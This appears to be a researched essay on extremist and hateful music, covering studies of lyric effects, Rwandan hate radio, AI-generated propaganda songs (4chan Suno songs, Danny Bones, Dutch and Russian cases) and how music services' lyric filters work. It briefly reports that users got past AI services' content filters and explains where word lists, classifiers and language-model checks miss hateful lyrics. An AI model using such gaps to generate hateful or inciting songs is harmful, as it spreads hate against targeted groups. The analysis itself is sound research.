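*Immediate Effects of Homicidal, Suicidal, and Nonviolent Heavy Metal and Rap Songs* describes an experiment with 175 undergraduates in which violent or suicidal content made no difference to suicidal thoughts, anxiety or self-esteem. The nonviolent rap song produced higher depression scores than the violent ones. Aggression and low mood are different outcomes, so these results don't contradict the other experiments, but they are a reason not to assume that dark lyrics harm listeners in every way.

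Nearly all of this research took place in laboratories and measured effects within minutes of the song. Harwood's review includes an exception, a study that found bars sold more alcohol when they played songs about drinking than when they played similar songs about other things. The customers had already decided to go to a bar. Perhaps extremist songs similarly have a small influence on people who are already inclined toward extremism.

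One experiment has also tested the kind of clip that white supremacists now post online. *Nightcore in Hyperborea* (2025), a master's thesis in security studies, examined a meme about Hyperborea, a mythical northern land that some conspiracy theorists call the birthplace of the white race. The clips typically set rapidly changing images to sped-up pop music. Each of the 113 participants was given one of four versions, which differed in image speed and music tempo. Neither had a significant effect on participants' emotions or their attitudes to the content.

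With fewer than 30 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. All four versions were also white supremacist posts, so it tested the effect of the editing, not whether such posts persuade people. More usefully, it found that most participants didn't recognise the content as harmful, so a platform that relies on users to report such clips will get reports of few of them.

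### What young Americans find offensive

People are presumably more willing to keep listening to a song that doesn't offend them. *The (non)offensive nature of “white power” music, a research note* (2026), published in *Criminology*, compares how offensive young Americans find white power, rap and heavy metal lyrics. White men of Generation Z, born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, found the white power lyrics less offensive than their Black peers did. The researchers conclude that white supremacist themes have become pervasive in mainstream society.

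That conclusion goes well beyond the finding. White power lyrics attack Black people, so a gap between Black and white listeners would be unsurprising in any decade. To show that the themes have spread, researchers would need to compare these results with those from older people or an earlier survey. Some of these young men may also take less offence because they sympathise with the lyrics, while others may just be used to ignoring crude words in songs.

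Comparing lyrics across genres is also awkward because a genre's reputation affects how people judge the words. *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music* reports experiments in which people rated lyrics more negatively when they were told the lyrics were rap than when they were told they were country or given no label. The supposed race of the lyricist made no difference. Harwood cites a similar study in which students expected the same lyrics to have better effects if they thought the lyrics came from a pop or country song instead of heavy metal or rap. A racist lyric in a gentle country arrangement may therefore raise less suspicion than it should, and a song generator can produce that arrangement as easily as any other.

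### A slogan heard 160 times a month

George Burdi's argument about repetition, in which a fan hears one slogan 160 times a month, is partly right. Harwood notes that people tolerate far more repetition in music than in speech, and that the phrases that get stuck in their heads usually come from songs. Fans also sing along. Older psychological research suggests that saying something can strengthen a person's belief in it, and Harwood thinks this is especially likely when people say it repeatedly and in an emotional state. Burdi's figure leaves out the times fans sing the slogan or have it stuck in their heads, so it may be too low.

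The argument is weakest where it assumes that people come to believe what they hear repeatedly. Primack and colleagues, whom Harwood cites, estimated that an average adolescent listener hears more than 30,000 references to alcohol and drugs in songs each year, and an average rap fan almost 90,000. Burdi's slogan comes to 1,920 hearings a year. If the number of repetitions were what mattered, nearly all rap fans would drink or use drugs.

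The content of lyrics may matter more than how often it is repeated. Martino and colleagues followed 12- to 17-year-olds over time and found that those who heard more sexually degrading lyrics tended to become sexually active earlier. They found no such link for sexual lyrics that weren't degrading. Following teenagers over time is more informative than surveying them once, but Harwood points out that these teenagers probably also watched the music videos. A comparable study of racist songs would need to record teenagers' views before they first heard the music and then follow them for years.

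Burdi's calculation is also based on someone who plays the same white power song five times a week. That person already likes the song, so most of the 160 hearings go to people the movement least needs to persuade. A curious teenager who comes across the song once in a feed hears the slogan eight times. Repetition might still keep fans loyal, which is valuable to a movement but different from converting new listeners.

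Singing or moving in time with others can change people's behavior, even without hateful lyrics. Wiltermuth and Heath asked students to sing either in time with each other or out of time, and then to divide tokens between themselves and the group. Those who had sung and moved in time gave the group more. In another experiment, by Wiltermuth, people who had walked in step with a leader were more willing to kill bugs when the leader told them to. These effects fit Futrell and Simi's view that gatherings do more than lyrics to bind a racist movement together, and a person listening through headphones would not experience them.

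### Hate radio in Rwanda

Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to test whether propaganda leads to murder. The closest substitute comes from the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular radio station founded by Hutu hardliners the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused.

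His method relies on Rwanda's hills. RTLM had two transmitters, and of two neighbouring villages at a similar distance from one of them, the first might receive the station while a hilltop blocked the signal to the second. The station's founders chose where to put the transmitters, but they didn't choose the hills. Yanagizawa-Drott used terrain maps and radio engineers' software to calculate what share of each village could receive RTLM. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 432,000 for violence by ordinary civilians. In simplified form, he estimated this equation for 1,065 villages:

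log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of village with reception) + village characteristics + commune effect + error

The village characteristics include altitude and distance from the transmitter. The commune effect limits the comparison to villages in the same commune, a small administrative district. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on which hills happened to block the signal, and β measures how participation changed with reception.

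Where reception of RTLM was one standard deviation higher, or about 23 percentage points, participation in the genocide was 12 to 13 percent higher. Reception of another station, which didn't incite genocide, had no such effect, so radio reception alone can't explain the result. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the prosecuted participants nationwide, or 10 percent, to RTLM. Among militia members, he attributes about 6,000 to reception in their own village and about 16,000 to reception in nearby villages. He suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of influential people, who then recruited others face to face.

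The main criticism of Yanagizawa-Drott's study is that it measured radio reception and had no data on who listened. Danning wrote *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) while working for an American free-speech organisation. He points out that Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Yanagizawa-Drott's measure might have counted him and his neighbours as barely exposed.

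This is a weakness, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard the station anyway, exposure differed less between villages than the data indicate, and the study would tend to underestimate RTLM's effect. It could overestimate the effect if this unmeasured listening followed a pattern connected with the violence. Danning suggests one possible source of bias, a government programme that had moved rural households to hillsides, where reception was good, or valley floors, where it was poor.

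Danning also tested whether reception helps predict which villages had more participants. Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly ranked two randomly chosen villages 64.4 percent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 percent without it. Even if reception caused a tenth of the violence, it could easily make no visible difference to such a rough ranking, especially when differences between communes already account for 72 percent of the variation in reception.

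Interviews with perpetrators are harder to dismiss. Danning cites Scott Straus, who interviewed 210 perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide and found that local people had mobilised most of them. Straus also notes that the radio station RTLM aired its most extreme broadcasts after most of the killing, though he found some evidence that it influenced hard-core participants. Researchers remained divided in 2024, when *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton) re-examined the station's links with the start of the killing and with participation in it.

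Propaganda may also affect people differently depending on what they already believe. Danning summarises research by Adena and colleagues, which found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism but reduced them where antisemitism had historically been low. If extremist songs work similarly, selection and influence would reinforce each other, because the people who seek out the songs would also be the most easily influenced by them.

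Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is exactly right, it doesn't isolate the effect of songs, because RTLM mixed music with news, gossip and phone-in shows. The EastAfrican's *The media’s role in Genocide Against Tutsi is still contested* describes how the station played popular music from neighbouring Zaire, which appealed particularly to younger listeners. Once the killing began, its presenters sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims. They also made clear that the government would not punish the killers and that Hutus who refused to take part were in danger themselves. Such promises and threats wouldn't be credible in an anonymous song on the internet.

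RTLM's music may only have attracted listeners to its talk, or some songs may have encouraged violence directly. Simon Bikindi, a Rwandan singer, faced genocide charges over his songs. Yanagizawa-Drott could not separate the effects of the music and the talk because the same transmitters carried both to the same villages.

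## How have extremists used AI-generated songs so far?

There is less evidence on AI-generated songs than on Rwandan radio. Researchers and reporters have found the songs online and noted their plays, views and chart positions where they could. Those figures show how widely a song spread but not how it affected listeners. The makers include anonymous forum users, a music producer whose company took money from a political party, supporters of Russia's war, and a Dutch hitmaker who turned out to have no extremist ties.

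### Songs made on forums

When ADL published its findings on Suno in June 2024, the songs were circulating on the message board 4chan, the forum Kiwi Farms and various Telegram channels, including a chat affiliated with the Goyim Defense League, an antisemitic and white supremacist group. Much of the material was mockery, including a workout song that praises Hitler, a song that makes light of the gas chambers, and a blues song full of stereotypes about Asians and Covid-19. Nearly all of this hate would be lawful in the United States. One user went further, posting the love song about burning down a federal building and vague death threats against a supposed global elite. Threats that vague would probably still fall short of the American test for incitement.

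*Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) found thousands of posts on 4chan's politics board devoted to making propaganda songs. Beginners post a song and ask for criticism, and more experienced users suggest changes to the lyrics, structure or style. Most users have chatbots write the lyrics because it takes less effort and, in Lopes's judgement, often produces better results. Users make several versions of the same hateful lyrics, as rock, country, pop or classical music, and label them by genre so that listeners can pick what they like. The songs are in at least five languages, including Arabic and Dutch. The AI services blocked many requests and banned some accounts, but determined users got around the filters.

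Most of these songs are racist or antisemitic abuse, which is lawful in the United States. But one urges lonely and suicidal listeners to carry out terrorist attacks in crowded public places, and it is the clearest example of extremist incitement among the AI-generated songs that researchers have described. Another possible example is a song in Taylor Swift's cloned voice that encourages violence against Black people. It circulated on Telegram, according to ArtsHub's *How AI music has become a common fixture of far-right hate*. Neither Lopes nor ArtsHub reports how many people heard these two songs.

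In *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism* (GAI stands for generative AI), Pieslak looked for listeners some months after ADL's report and found very few. One Suno song sympathetic to Hitler had 158 plays. Stormfront, a long-running white supremacist forum, had two threads about AI music, which together lasted about three months and involved four people. It is hard to tell whether Lopes's thousands of 4chan posts came from a large crowd or a few dozen enthusiasts, because 4chan users post anonymously.

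The 4chan users wanted a wider audience. One proposed that everyone like and comment on the songs on mainstream platforms, so that the algorithms might show them to more than 50,000 people. But several others said that they now listened only to songs they had made themselves. One of them had two full albums and 40 published songs. Lopes worries that this habit will push people deeper into their beliefs, and it might, since singing or repeating an idea can strengthen belief in it. But it also means that many of these songs are heard only by the person who generated them, who already agreed with the lyrics.

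### Elections and riots in 2024

Other songs reached people who had never visited such forums. During the French elections of 2024, "Je partira pas", an AI-generated song calling for deportations, spread across YouTube, TikTok and X. It celebrates the prospect of Jordan Bardella, the leader of the far-right National Rally, taking power and migrants having to go home. Users paired it with videos of dances and rallies, and translated it into other languages. Calling for deportations can be political protest, but this song also ridicules Muslims' clothing and prayer, which makes it closer to lawful hate. However, France restricts racist speech more tightly than the United States does.

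The youth wing of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) released a dance track about deporting immigrants. Its AI-generated video shows migrants being sent away while blond people celebrate. ArtsHub counts the track among AI-generated songs but describes only the video as AI-generated.

"Verknallt in einen Talahon", which roughly means "In love with a Talahon", was a bigger commercial success. "Talahon" is a derogatory word for young men from migrant families, and far-right groups use it often. The song was made with Udio, became popular on TikTok and Spotify, and entered the top 50 of the German charts in August 2024. It is mockery, at worst lawful hate, and nothing in ArtsHub's account suggests incitement or connects the song to a far-right organisation. A comic song about a stereotype can also amuse people who would never vote for the AfD, so it is hard to say how much of its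 success, if any, is due to extremism.

Songs in politicians' cloned voices were also popular. A rap in Donald Trump's voice reached number two on iTunes' rap chart in mid-2023, before the current song generators were widely available. "Babam Bam", in the cloned voice of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, gained millions of views in short videos. ArtsHub mentions it alongside Hindu nationalist songs that spread hatred of Muslims, but doesn't describe its lyrics. The Trump rap, at least, looks more like entertainment for his supporters than extremist propaganda.

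Lopes links one group of songs to the British riots of summer 2024. The riots followed a stabbing attack in Southport on 29 July. Social media accounts falsely claimed that the attacker was a Muslim who had recently arrived by boat, and according to *From Disinformation to Violence* these claims drove attacks on a local mosque and other Muslim targets. The attacker was Welsh, from a Rwandan Christian background. When that came out, the rioters turned on immigrants in general, and in two cities they tried to set fire to hotels housing refugees.

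ArtsHub later searched for the town's name on Suno and Udio and found many songs that blamed Muslims. Lopes cites Guardian reporting that Suno songs circulated in Facebook groups and may have contributed to the violence. Lopes offers no evidence that any rioter had heard one, and the timing suggests that the songs' role was small. By 30 July, one day after the stabbing, posts stating or speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant, refugee or foreigner had at least 27 million impressions, according to a count that GNET cites, so any song made after that repeated a rumour that had already spread widely.

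The songs could still have helped to keep people angry over the following days. A song that makes a false accusation is mostly lawful hate speech when there is no unrest. It is more dangerous during a riot, when a song that told listeners whom to attack would be incitement. ArtsHub describes false accusations in the songs but no such instructions.

### The Dutch song against asylum centres

During the campaign for the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, an AI-generated song by JW "Broken Veteran" became a national hit. Its title means "We say no, no, no to an AZC", the Dutch abbreviation for a centre that houses asylum seekers. The song passed a million streams in 13 days and reached number two in Spotify's Top 50 for the Netherlands, according to *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026) by the Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory (HEIO), a group of five organisations that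 monitored the campaign online. By the end of October, people had used the song in more than 2,500 TikTok videos.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee, tegen een AZC*, a hardcore dance mix peaked at number five in the Single Top 100, a national chart. The entry puts total streams at more than 1.5 million by 11 November. The song disappeared from streaming services that day because its distributor had withdrawn it, but it was back within days.

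HEIO investigated whether the artist had extremist affiliations or was operating from abroad. It found neither, so it kept his name private. This makes the song an awkward example of extremist use of AI. Opposing an asylum centre is ordinary politics in the Netherlands, and HEIO calls the track a protest song. But according to Dutch headlines collected in OECD's *AI-Generated Anti-Asylum Song Sparks Outcry in the Netherlands*, the singer Sophie Straat found it terrifying and dangerous, and the broadcaster BNNVARA called it racist.

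A song whose title rejects a type of building is still best described as political protest. But people who post it under their own videos can give it a nastier meaning, and HEIO thinks something like this happened. It compares the song to a craze in Germany that didn't need AI, in which people were filmed singing a xenophobic slogan to a well-known dance track associated with the DJ Gigi D'Agostino.

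Straat's supporters fought back by streaming one of her songs until it overtook the anti-asylum song and, in the second week of November, became the most-streamed song on Spotify in the Netherlands. Ad Valvas, a university newspaper in Amsterdam, reported that some people had played it on repeat, or with the sound off for hours, until they learned that such plays didn't count. A few thousand organised people can evidently move a small country's chart a long way, though fans of the anti-asylum song may not have used the same tactics.

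### Danny Bones, a rapper for hire

Danny Bones is an AI-generated white nationalist British rapper who first appeared in late 2025. He is a skinhead who raps about immigration, high taxes and national decline. In his videos he leads crowds of men with English flags, throws a man to the ground and deports him, and fights a civil war against Islamists. A group called the Node Project created him and described itself as a creative experiment with no ties to any movement.

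Within months, the AI rapper Danny Bones was being used in party politics. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) revealed that Advance UK, a small party to the right of Nigel Farage's Reform UK, paid the Node Project for its main campaign video before a parliamentary by-election in Manchester in February 2026. The two-minute film is a patriotic montage of British history set to the instrumental part of one Danny Bones track, and the narrator speaks a line from another. It drew nearly 250,000 views and, according to Ben Habib, the party's leader at the time, an ovation at the party conference. The head of Shout Out UK, a political literacy organisation, called it the first documented case of a registered British party paying for content from an AI influencer of this kind.

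The party's candidate also announced that Amelia, a purple-haired character who appears in Danny Bones videos, had endorsed him. Shout Out UK had created Amelia for a government-funded game meant to steer teenagers away from extremism, but the online far right had taken her over.

The makers stayed anonymous until August, when Williamson, Childs and Webb (2026), in *Revealed*, identified them as Denver Bamber, a music producer from Greater Manchester who works mainly with Black British rappers, and Theo Blackledge, an animator from Liverpool. Both confirmed their roles. Bamber says the lyrics are deliberately provocative political art, and denies that the pair stayed anonymous because they feared a backlash.

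The candidate's expenses include £4,000 paid to Bamber's company for videos. Bamber says this was for creative work unconnected to the Node Project or Danny Bones. But in March, the party and the Node Project had both told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the party paid for the campaign film, which the Node Project had produced. Both accounts can be true only if the £4,000 and the payment for the campaign film were for different videos.

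The Greens won the by-election, but Danny Bones's audience kept growing. In March his four tracks had more than 250,000 Spotify streams in total, and short clips had 2.7 million views across three platforms. In May the far-right activist Tommy Robinson (real name Stephen Yaxley-Lennon) had the video for "This Is England" played at a rally outside Parliament. In June, Mendez (2026) found in *Danny Bones* that the rapper's top track alone had close to 500,000 streams and that he had 29,000 monthly listeners. By then he was campaigning in another constituency for Restore Britain, a newer far-right party. By August, Williamson and colleagues had counted more than half a million Spotify streams and 4.5 million YouTube views. Spotify growth may have slowed over the summer, but the June and August Spotify figures are too rough to be sure.

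Most of this material is lawful hate mixed with party politics. The videos target Muslims and migrants, and a song on the album released in June includes the question of whether Jews or Freemasons run the world. Bamber defends the line by saying it is a question. One video shows a crowd of men in balaclavas invading Parliament, with a disclaimer that it doesn't encourage violence or any other crime. TikTok banned the account for hate speech, while Spotify's human reviewers found that the tracks broke no rules. The platforms may have disagreed partly because they reviewed different material, as the images in the videos are more violent than most of the lyrics.

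After the bans, a video showed Danny Bones asking his followers whether the platforms objected to the music or the message, and the Node Project described the bans as an organised cancellation. An invented rapper can claim persecution as easily as the old white power bands did. His makers used the attention to promote him on X.

### Songs for Russia's war

The largest collection of AI-generated propaganda songs comes from the war in Ukraine. Terrecon, a Ukrainian threat-analysis organisation that supports the government in Kyiv, catalogued 981 songs that it considers pro-Russian war propaganda. Главком's *Російська пропаганда отримала новий інструмент* (2026) reported the count, citing a New York Times investigation published on 2 October. The songs range from sentimental ballads to heavy rock and are on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and Deezer, with millions of plays in total. Most of those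 that Terrecon could date appeared after 2024, once Suno and Udio were popular.

One of the most popular AI-generated pro-war songs is a Russian rock ode to two artillery systems, made with Suno. It gained more than two million YouTube views in two years. 24 Канал's *Россия заваливает стриминги ИИ-песнями с антиукраинской пропагандой и прославлением войны* (2026) reports that the person who posted it lives in a settlement near Tyumen, in Siberia. Another well-liked song is about a dead soldier and the child he left behind.

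These songs don't fit easily into the categories of incitement, hate and protest, because they support a government that is already at war. An elegy for a soldier is ordinary wartime sentiment, even when the war is an invasion. Terrecon also found songs that portray Ukrainians as enemies in ethnic terms, which is hate. Someone who supports the invasion would dispute which songs belong in Terrecon's catalogue. Terrecon helps one side in the war and isn't a neutral judge, so its counts of songs and views are easier to trust than its labels.

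Nobody has established how far the Russian government was involved. A state-backed institute in Moscow said in September that it had supported more than 350 artistic projects about the war, but it isn't clear whether these include any of the songs. Individuals, such as an artillery enthusiast in Siberia, might make them without government encouragement.

Ukrainian intelligence does blame Russia for an earlier set of songs, in Ukrainian, which encouraged men to avoid military service. They first went viral in 2023, according to Sounding Out!, a blog about the study of sound. The best known, "Mother, I Am a Draft Dodger", existed in many versions. The blog's *Mimicked Voices and Nonhuman Listening* describes how the songs set off a TikTok challenge in 2024 that encouraged men to flee the country and party abroad. So people responded to the songs, if only by posting their own videos. It is unclear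 how many men left Ukraine because of the songs, and those with a strong reason to avoid the front had little need of a song to persuade them.

### Jihadist songs and the argument over permission

Sources disagree about whether jihadists have used AI-generated music. *AI Jihad* (Siegel, 2024) reported in February 2024 that people had posted large numbers of TikTok videos in which cartoon characters and famous YouTubers, including SpongeBob SquarePants and MrBeast, seemed to sing battle nasheeds. The makers used voice cloning, which generates speech or singing that imitates a particular person. Some videos had hundreds of thousands of views. Siegel thinks the makers wanted to attract young viewers, who would follow an account for the characters and then see more extreme posts. Songs that glorify fighting for al-Qaeda or the Islamic State are closer to incitement than most far-right parodies,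 regardless of whose voice is imitated.

Pieslak wrote later the same year that no music or recitation from the jihadist world appeared to be AI-generated. He argued that a group caught using AI in official propaganda would look illegitimate, especially to traditionalists, and that any AI music would probably come from hobbyists with no formal connection to a group.

Siegel and Pieslak mostly agree if official outlets and supporters are considered separately. Siegel attributes the videos to "affiliates or sympathisers" of the two groups, though he sometimes writes as if the groups themselves had planned them. He identifies no official outlet behind any of the songs. Pieslak's argument is mainly about official propaganda, and nothing in Siegel's article contradicts it. But Pieslak also treated the hobbyists' songs as a future development, although Siegel had already described something very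 similar. Pieslak may have overlooked the TikTok videos, or he may not have counted a nasheed in a cartoon character's voice as AI-generated music, since cloning a voice is different from asking Suno to compose a new song.

Islamic State supporters argued in 2024 about whether Islam permits AI. Afghan Witness' *ISKP* describes the dispute, which was about newscasts rather than songs. (ISKP is Islamic State Khorasan Province, Islamic State's branch centred on Afghanistan.) A supporter called Hisad began posting videos with AI newsreaders in a pro-Islamic State chat group that March. Some members objected that Islam forbids making images of living beings. Hisad blurred the newsreaders' faces, but critics replied that any animation of a human was still forbidden.

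Others objected to the voices because developers had trained the speech software on recordings of people they considered apostates and disbelievers. They said such voices must not recite the Quran or read the Islamic State's news. Members suggested that Hisad record his own voice and show an animated flag instead, but he kept posting AI newscasts. A separate outlet, Khurasan TV, released at least eight in May and June. The first carried a claim of responsibility for an attack in Afghanistan that killed three Spanish tourists. The outlet seemed to act independently of the group's established media.

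The ban on images wouldn't affect a nasheed that people only listen to. But the objection to unbelievers' voices would apply to a generated nasheed at least as strongly as to a newscast, since an unaccompanied song is almost entirely voice. That gives official outlets a reason to avoid song generators, in addition to the reputational risk that Pieslak describes. The objection didn't deter whoever generated a song about holy war in SpongeBob's voice. Afghan Witness expected AI newscasts to remain a passing trend among younger supporters.

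### Does AI make the music more effective?

Pieslak doubted that AI songs would matter much to extremist movements. Hardly anyone listened to them, and he thought a machine's parody could never mean to white supremacists what a Skrewdriver song means, because human relationships are what advance a hateful ideology. Lopes was more worried, because a novice can now make a polished song in any genre in minutes, at little cost. Both wrote in 2024, and the audiences for AI songs have changed a great deal since then.

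| Song or act | Period | Reported audience | Closest category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Hitler song on Suno | 2024 | 158 plays | Lawful hate | Pieslak |
| Voice-cloned nasheeds | 2023–24 | Hundreds of thousands of views for some videos | Extremist propaganda, some of it close to incitement | Siegel |
| "Verknallt in einen Talahon" | August 2024 | Top 50 in Germany | Mockery, at worst lawful hate | ArtsHub |
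| Dutch song against asylum centres | October–November 2025 | No. 2 on Spotify Netherlands | Political protest | HEIO |
| Danny Bones | Late 2025–August 2026 | 500,000+ Spotify streams, 4.5 million YouTube views | Lawful hate and party politics | Williamson and colleagues |
| Russian artillery song | 2024–26 | 2 million+ YouTube views | War propaganda | Главком |

Pieslak's point about tiny audiences no longer holds for AI-generated political songs in general, though it may well hold for the kind of song he described. None of the popular songs praises Hitler or jokes about gas chambers, and the one that did best in the charts is also the mildest. This fits Corte and Edwards's argument about the appeal of vague lyrics. The cloned nasheeds are a partial exception because they were extreme, although the cartoon characters made them look harmless.

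Some of the audience figures are also less reliable than they look. Pulse Z, a European youth magazine, repeats an estimate that 85 percent of streams on AI-generated tracks are fraudulent. Fraudsters usually want royalties, so a famous protest song probably has a much higher share of real listeners than an obscure track. Still, stream counts don't show how many people listened. A million streams could come from a million people listening once or 20,000 people listening 50 times each.

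The argument about authenticity has been less accurate, at least in predicting who would listen. In a study by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97 percent of respondents couldn't distinguish fully AI-generated music from human recordings, DW reported. Listeners who know a singer is artificial don't necessarily mind either. Danny Bones's streams kept rising after the Bureau of Investigative Journalism exposed him as an invention in March 2026. His makers called his album "Slopaganda", after the insulting term for low-quality AI content. Mendez cites an analysis of the 2025 German and Dutch elections which found that AI content kept its emotional impact even when people recognised it as AI.

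Pieslak also predicted that organised extremists would be reluctant to treat such music as their own. There is some evidence against that, since Advance UK commissioned a video from the makers of the fictional rapper Danny Bones, and his song was played at Robinson's rally. But Advance UK wanted votes and Robinson wanted a large crowd, so both had good reason to use whatever is popular. A neo-Nazi group whose members have known the same bands for 20 years might still find Danny Bones ridiculous. The historian of propaganda Nina Khrushcheva makes a similar point about the Russian songs, in Главком's summary. Soviet war songs often came from people who had lived through the Second World War, and the new ones imitate the style without drawing on that experience. This may limit how much such songs come to mean to people over many years, but two years of YouTube views are too short a record to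 tell.

Lopes is right that the songs are cheap and quick to make. Reporters at The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used widely available tools to produce tracks in the style of Danny Bones within minutes. Lopes told them that similar music would once have taken months, though that estimate fits a slick rap track better than white power rock, which was never hard to make. The tools help people with no band the most. The best example is the Dutch song, which reached number two and was made by an individual with no known organisation behind him.

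Danny Bones is a weaker example of AI helping extremists find an audience than he seems. Bamber's songs for other artists had 120 million streams in 2025, he sells branding advice to musicians for £500, and Blackledge has hundreds of thousands of followers for his animations. They might have found an audience for a far-right rapper without AI, but they would have needed a performer willing to put his face and career behind the songs. AI removed that need, which may matter more to a movement than saving a few weeks in a studio.

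Making songs easier to produce also doesn't guarantee them an audience. Terrecon's catalogue has nearly a thousand songs, and one of them accounts for at least two million of the views. If most of the others have small audiences, as is usual in music, another thousand songs would add few views, though each would be another chance at a hit. HEIO similarly judged that, across the Dutch campaign as a whole, AI mostly intensified what was already happening by making content cheaper to produce and easier to spread.

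The choice of genre is probably the most useful thing AI offers extremists. Far-right musicians have long borrowed styles, but they needed people who could play the music. The researcher Imogen Richards told ArtsHub that the Ku Klux Klan released its own versions of folk-revival records in the 1950s and 1960s, and that white supremacists moved into punk when they saw how popular it was. Danny Bones raps over drum and bass and drill, styles that Black British musicians created, and Mendez finds it absurd that a white nationalist should sound like this. Young British listeners may just hear music they already like. The same applies to sentimental ballads for older Russians and a hardcore mix for Dutch clubs. A familiar style removes one reason to switch the song off, but no one has yet tested whether it makes listeners more likely to accept the message.

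Musicians don't need AI to reach a large audience, however. Ultima Thule, a human band, had more chart success in Sweden than any of these AI-generated acts has had anywhere. These cases suggest that AI has made it much easier for outsiders to reach a large audience with a hateful or hostile song. There is no good evidence that such songs persuade listeners any better than human-made ones.

Streams are even weaker evidence of recruitment. Danny Bones had 29,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in June 2026. By 9 August, the Node Project had 143 supporters on a donation site, about one for every 200 listeners, and they had given a little over £2,000. Even with the £4,000 from the election expenses, the total is about what a handful of small far-right concerts earn in Germany, by ICCT's figures, though it excludes sales of the Node Project's £35 T-shirts. Donating towards a fictional rapper's next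 video also takes much less commitment than joining a party. Neither Lopes nor the reporters who covered Danny Bones identify anyone who joined an extremist group or committed violence because of an AI-generated song.

If recruitment does happen, it will probably depend on where a song leads its listeners. The Dutch song's maker belonged to no extremist group, so its fans had nothing to join. Danny Bones's accounts repost Robinson and Rupert Lowe, the leader of Restore Britain, and tell followers which party to support. These posts point fans to real organisations with meetings and marches, where they can meet the kind of people who would have handed them a CD under the old Schoolyard plan.

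## How do lyric filters work, and why do they miss hateful songs?

Udio produced the Talahon hit and Suno produced the ode to Russian artillery, although both services were already screening requests in 2024. Neither song necessarily means the screening failed, because mockery and wartime pride may not break a company's rules. But ADL also found Suno songs with racist slurs in the vocals, which clearly broke the rules and which a lyric filter is supposed to stop.

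### From word lists to language models

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The service searches the prompt and lyrics for each word and refuses the request if it finds one. This takes almost no time or money, and the company can easily tell a user why it refused a request.

Word lists block harmless lyrics and miss hateful ones. A filter that looks for banned strings of letters inside longer words also blocks harmless words. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. Matching only whole words avoids this problem but misses any variant that isn't on the list. Word lists also treat a slur used to attack someone the same as a slur in a song about being the target of one.

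To train a classifier, people label thousands of texts as hateful or acceptable, and the software learns which combinations of words go with each label. It then gives new lyrics a score between 0 and 1, and the company blocks songs that reach a threshold it has chosen. A verse with no listed words can still score highly if it resembles verses labelled hateful. A lower threshold blocks more hateful songs but also more harmless ones. The scores also reflect the labellers' opinions and the limits of their examples. A classifier trained on social media posts may do badly on lyrics, which are full of metaphor and of characters who say things the songwriter doesn't believe.

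The third method is to have a language model check the whole request against plain-language instructions. Kim and colleagues did this for Music Arena, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Kim and colleagues allow swearing in heavy metal but not in a nursery rhyme, a rule that would be hard to write as a word list. The same flexibility about racism could let through white power rock, where racist lyrics are typical. Only the swearing rule depends on style, however, and GPT-4o is supposed to reject "culturally insensitive themes" in any genre. That phrase is rather vague. It plainly covers a song full of ethnic stereotypes, but a model might not apply it to a solemn ballad about a mass murderer. Anyone can inspect the site's code, but the paper does not measure how often the check makes mistakes.

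Music Arena's check also happens before any lyrics exist. Riffusion's FUZZ, a commercial model that the site supports, writes its lyrics together with the audio, so GPT-4o screens the description but not the lyrics. This matters less when someone can supply only a description, because they have little control over the wording. It would matter much more on a service that accepted finished lyrics but screened only the description.

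### What the companies say they block

Companies publish much more about their rules, which determine what they can punish, than about their filters, which determine what they stop in advance. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026) prohibit songs that incite violence or promote hate speech. *People are using AI music generators to create hateful songs* (Wiggers, 2024) reports that Udio said in 2024 that it bans hate speech too. Udio's help page, *Answers to common copyright related questions*, covers the use of other people's lyrics.

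| Service | Hate and extremism | What requests must not contain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Bans hate speech, credible threats, terrorism and the glorification of violence | Derogatory terms, excessive profanity, names of well-known people, copyrighted terms | Suno |
| Google Lyria | Bans hateful and violent uses, and content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism | Anything that triggers the safety filters, including requests for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics | Google |
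| ElevenLabs Music | Bans songs that incite violence or promote hate speech | Names of artists, songwriters, publishers and labels; song and album titles; distinctive lyrics from existing songs | ElevenLabs |
| Udio | Bans hate speech, by its own account in 2024 | Other people's lyrics, unless the user has permission | Wiggers; Udio |

Suno's rules have become clearer. In 2024, ADL complained that Suno's terms listed "hateful" in a long string of adjectives ending in "otherwise objectionable", and asked for more specific rules. The current guidelines name hate speech and terrorism, and Suno's Safety Center adds glorification of violence. That last category covers a song praising the Christchurch murderer much better than a ban on threats does.

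Suno admits on its help page that its filter will miss some songs, and it expects users to report them. But songs are "Link Only" by default, and appear on the user's public profile only if the user makes them public. When someone posts a link in a racist Telegram channel, most of the people who hear the song wanted to hear it and are unlikely to report it.

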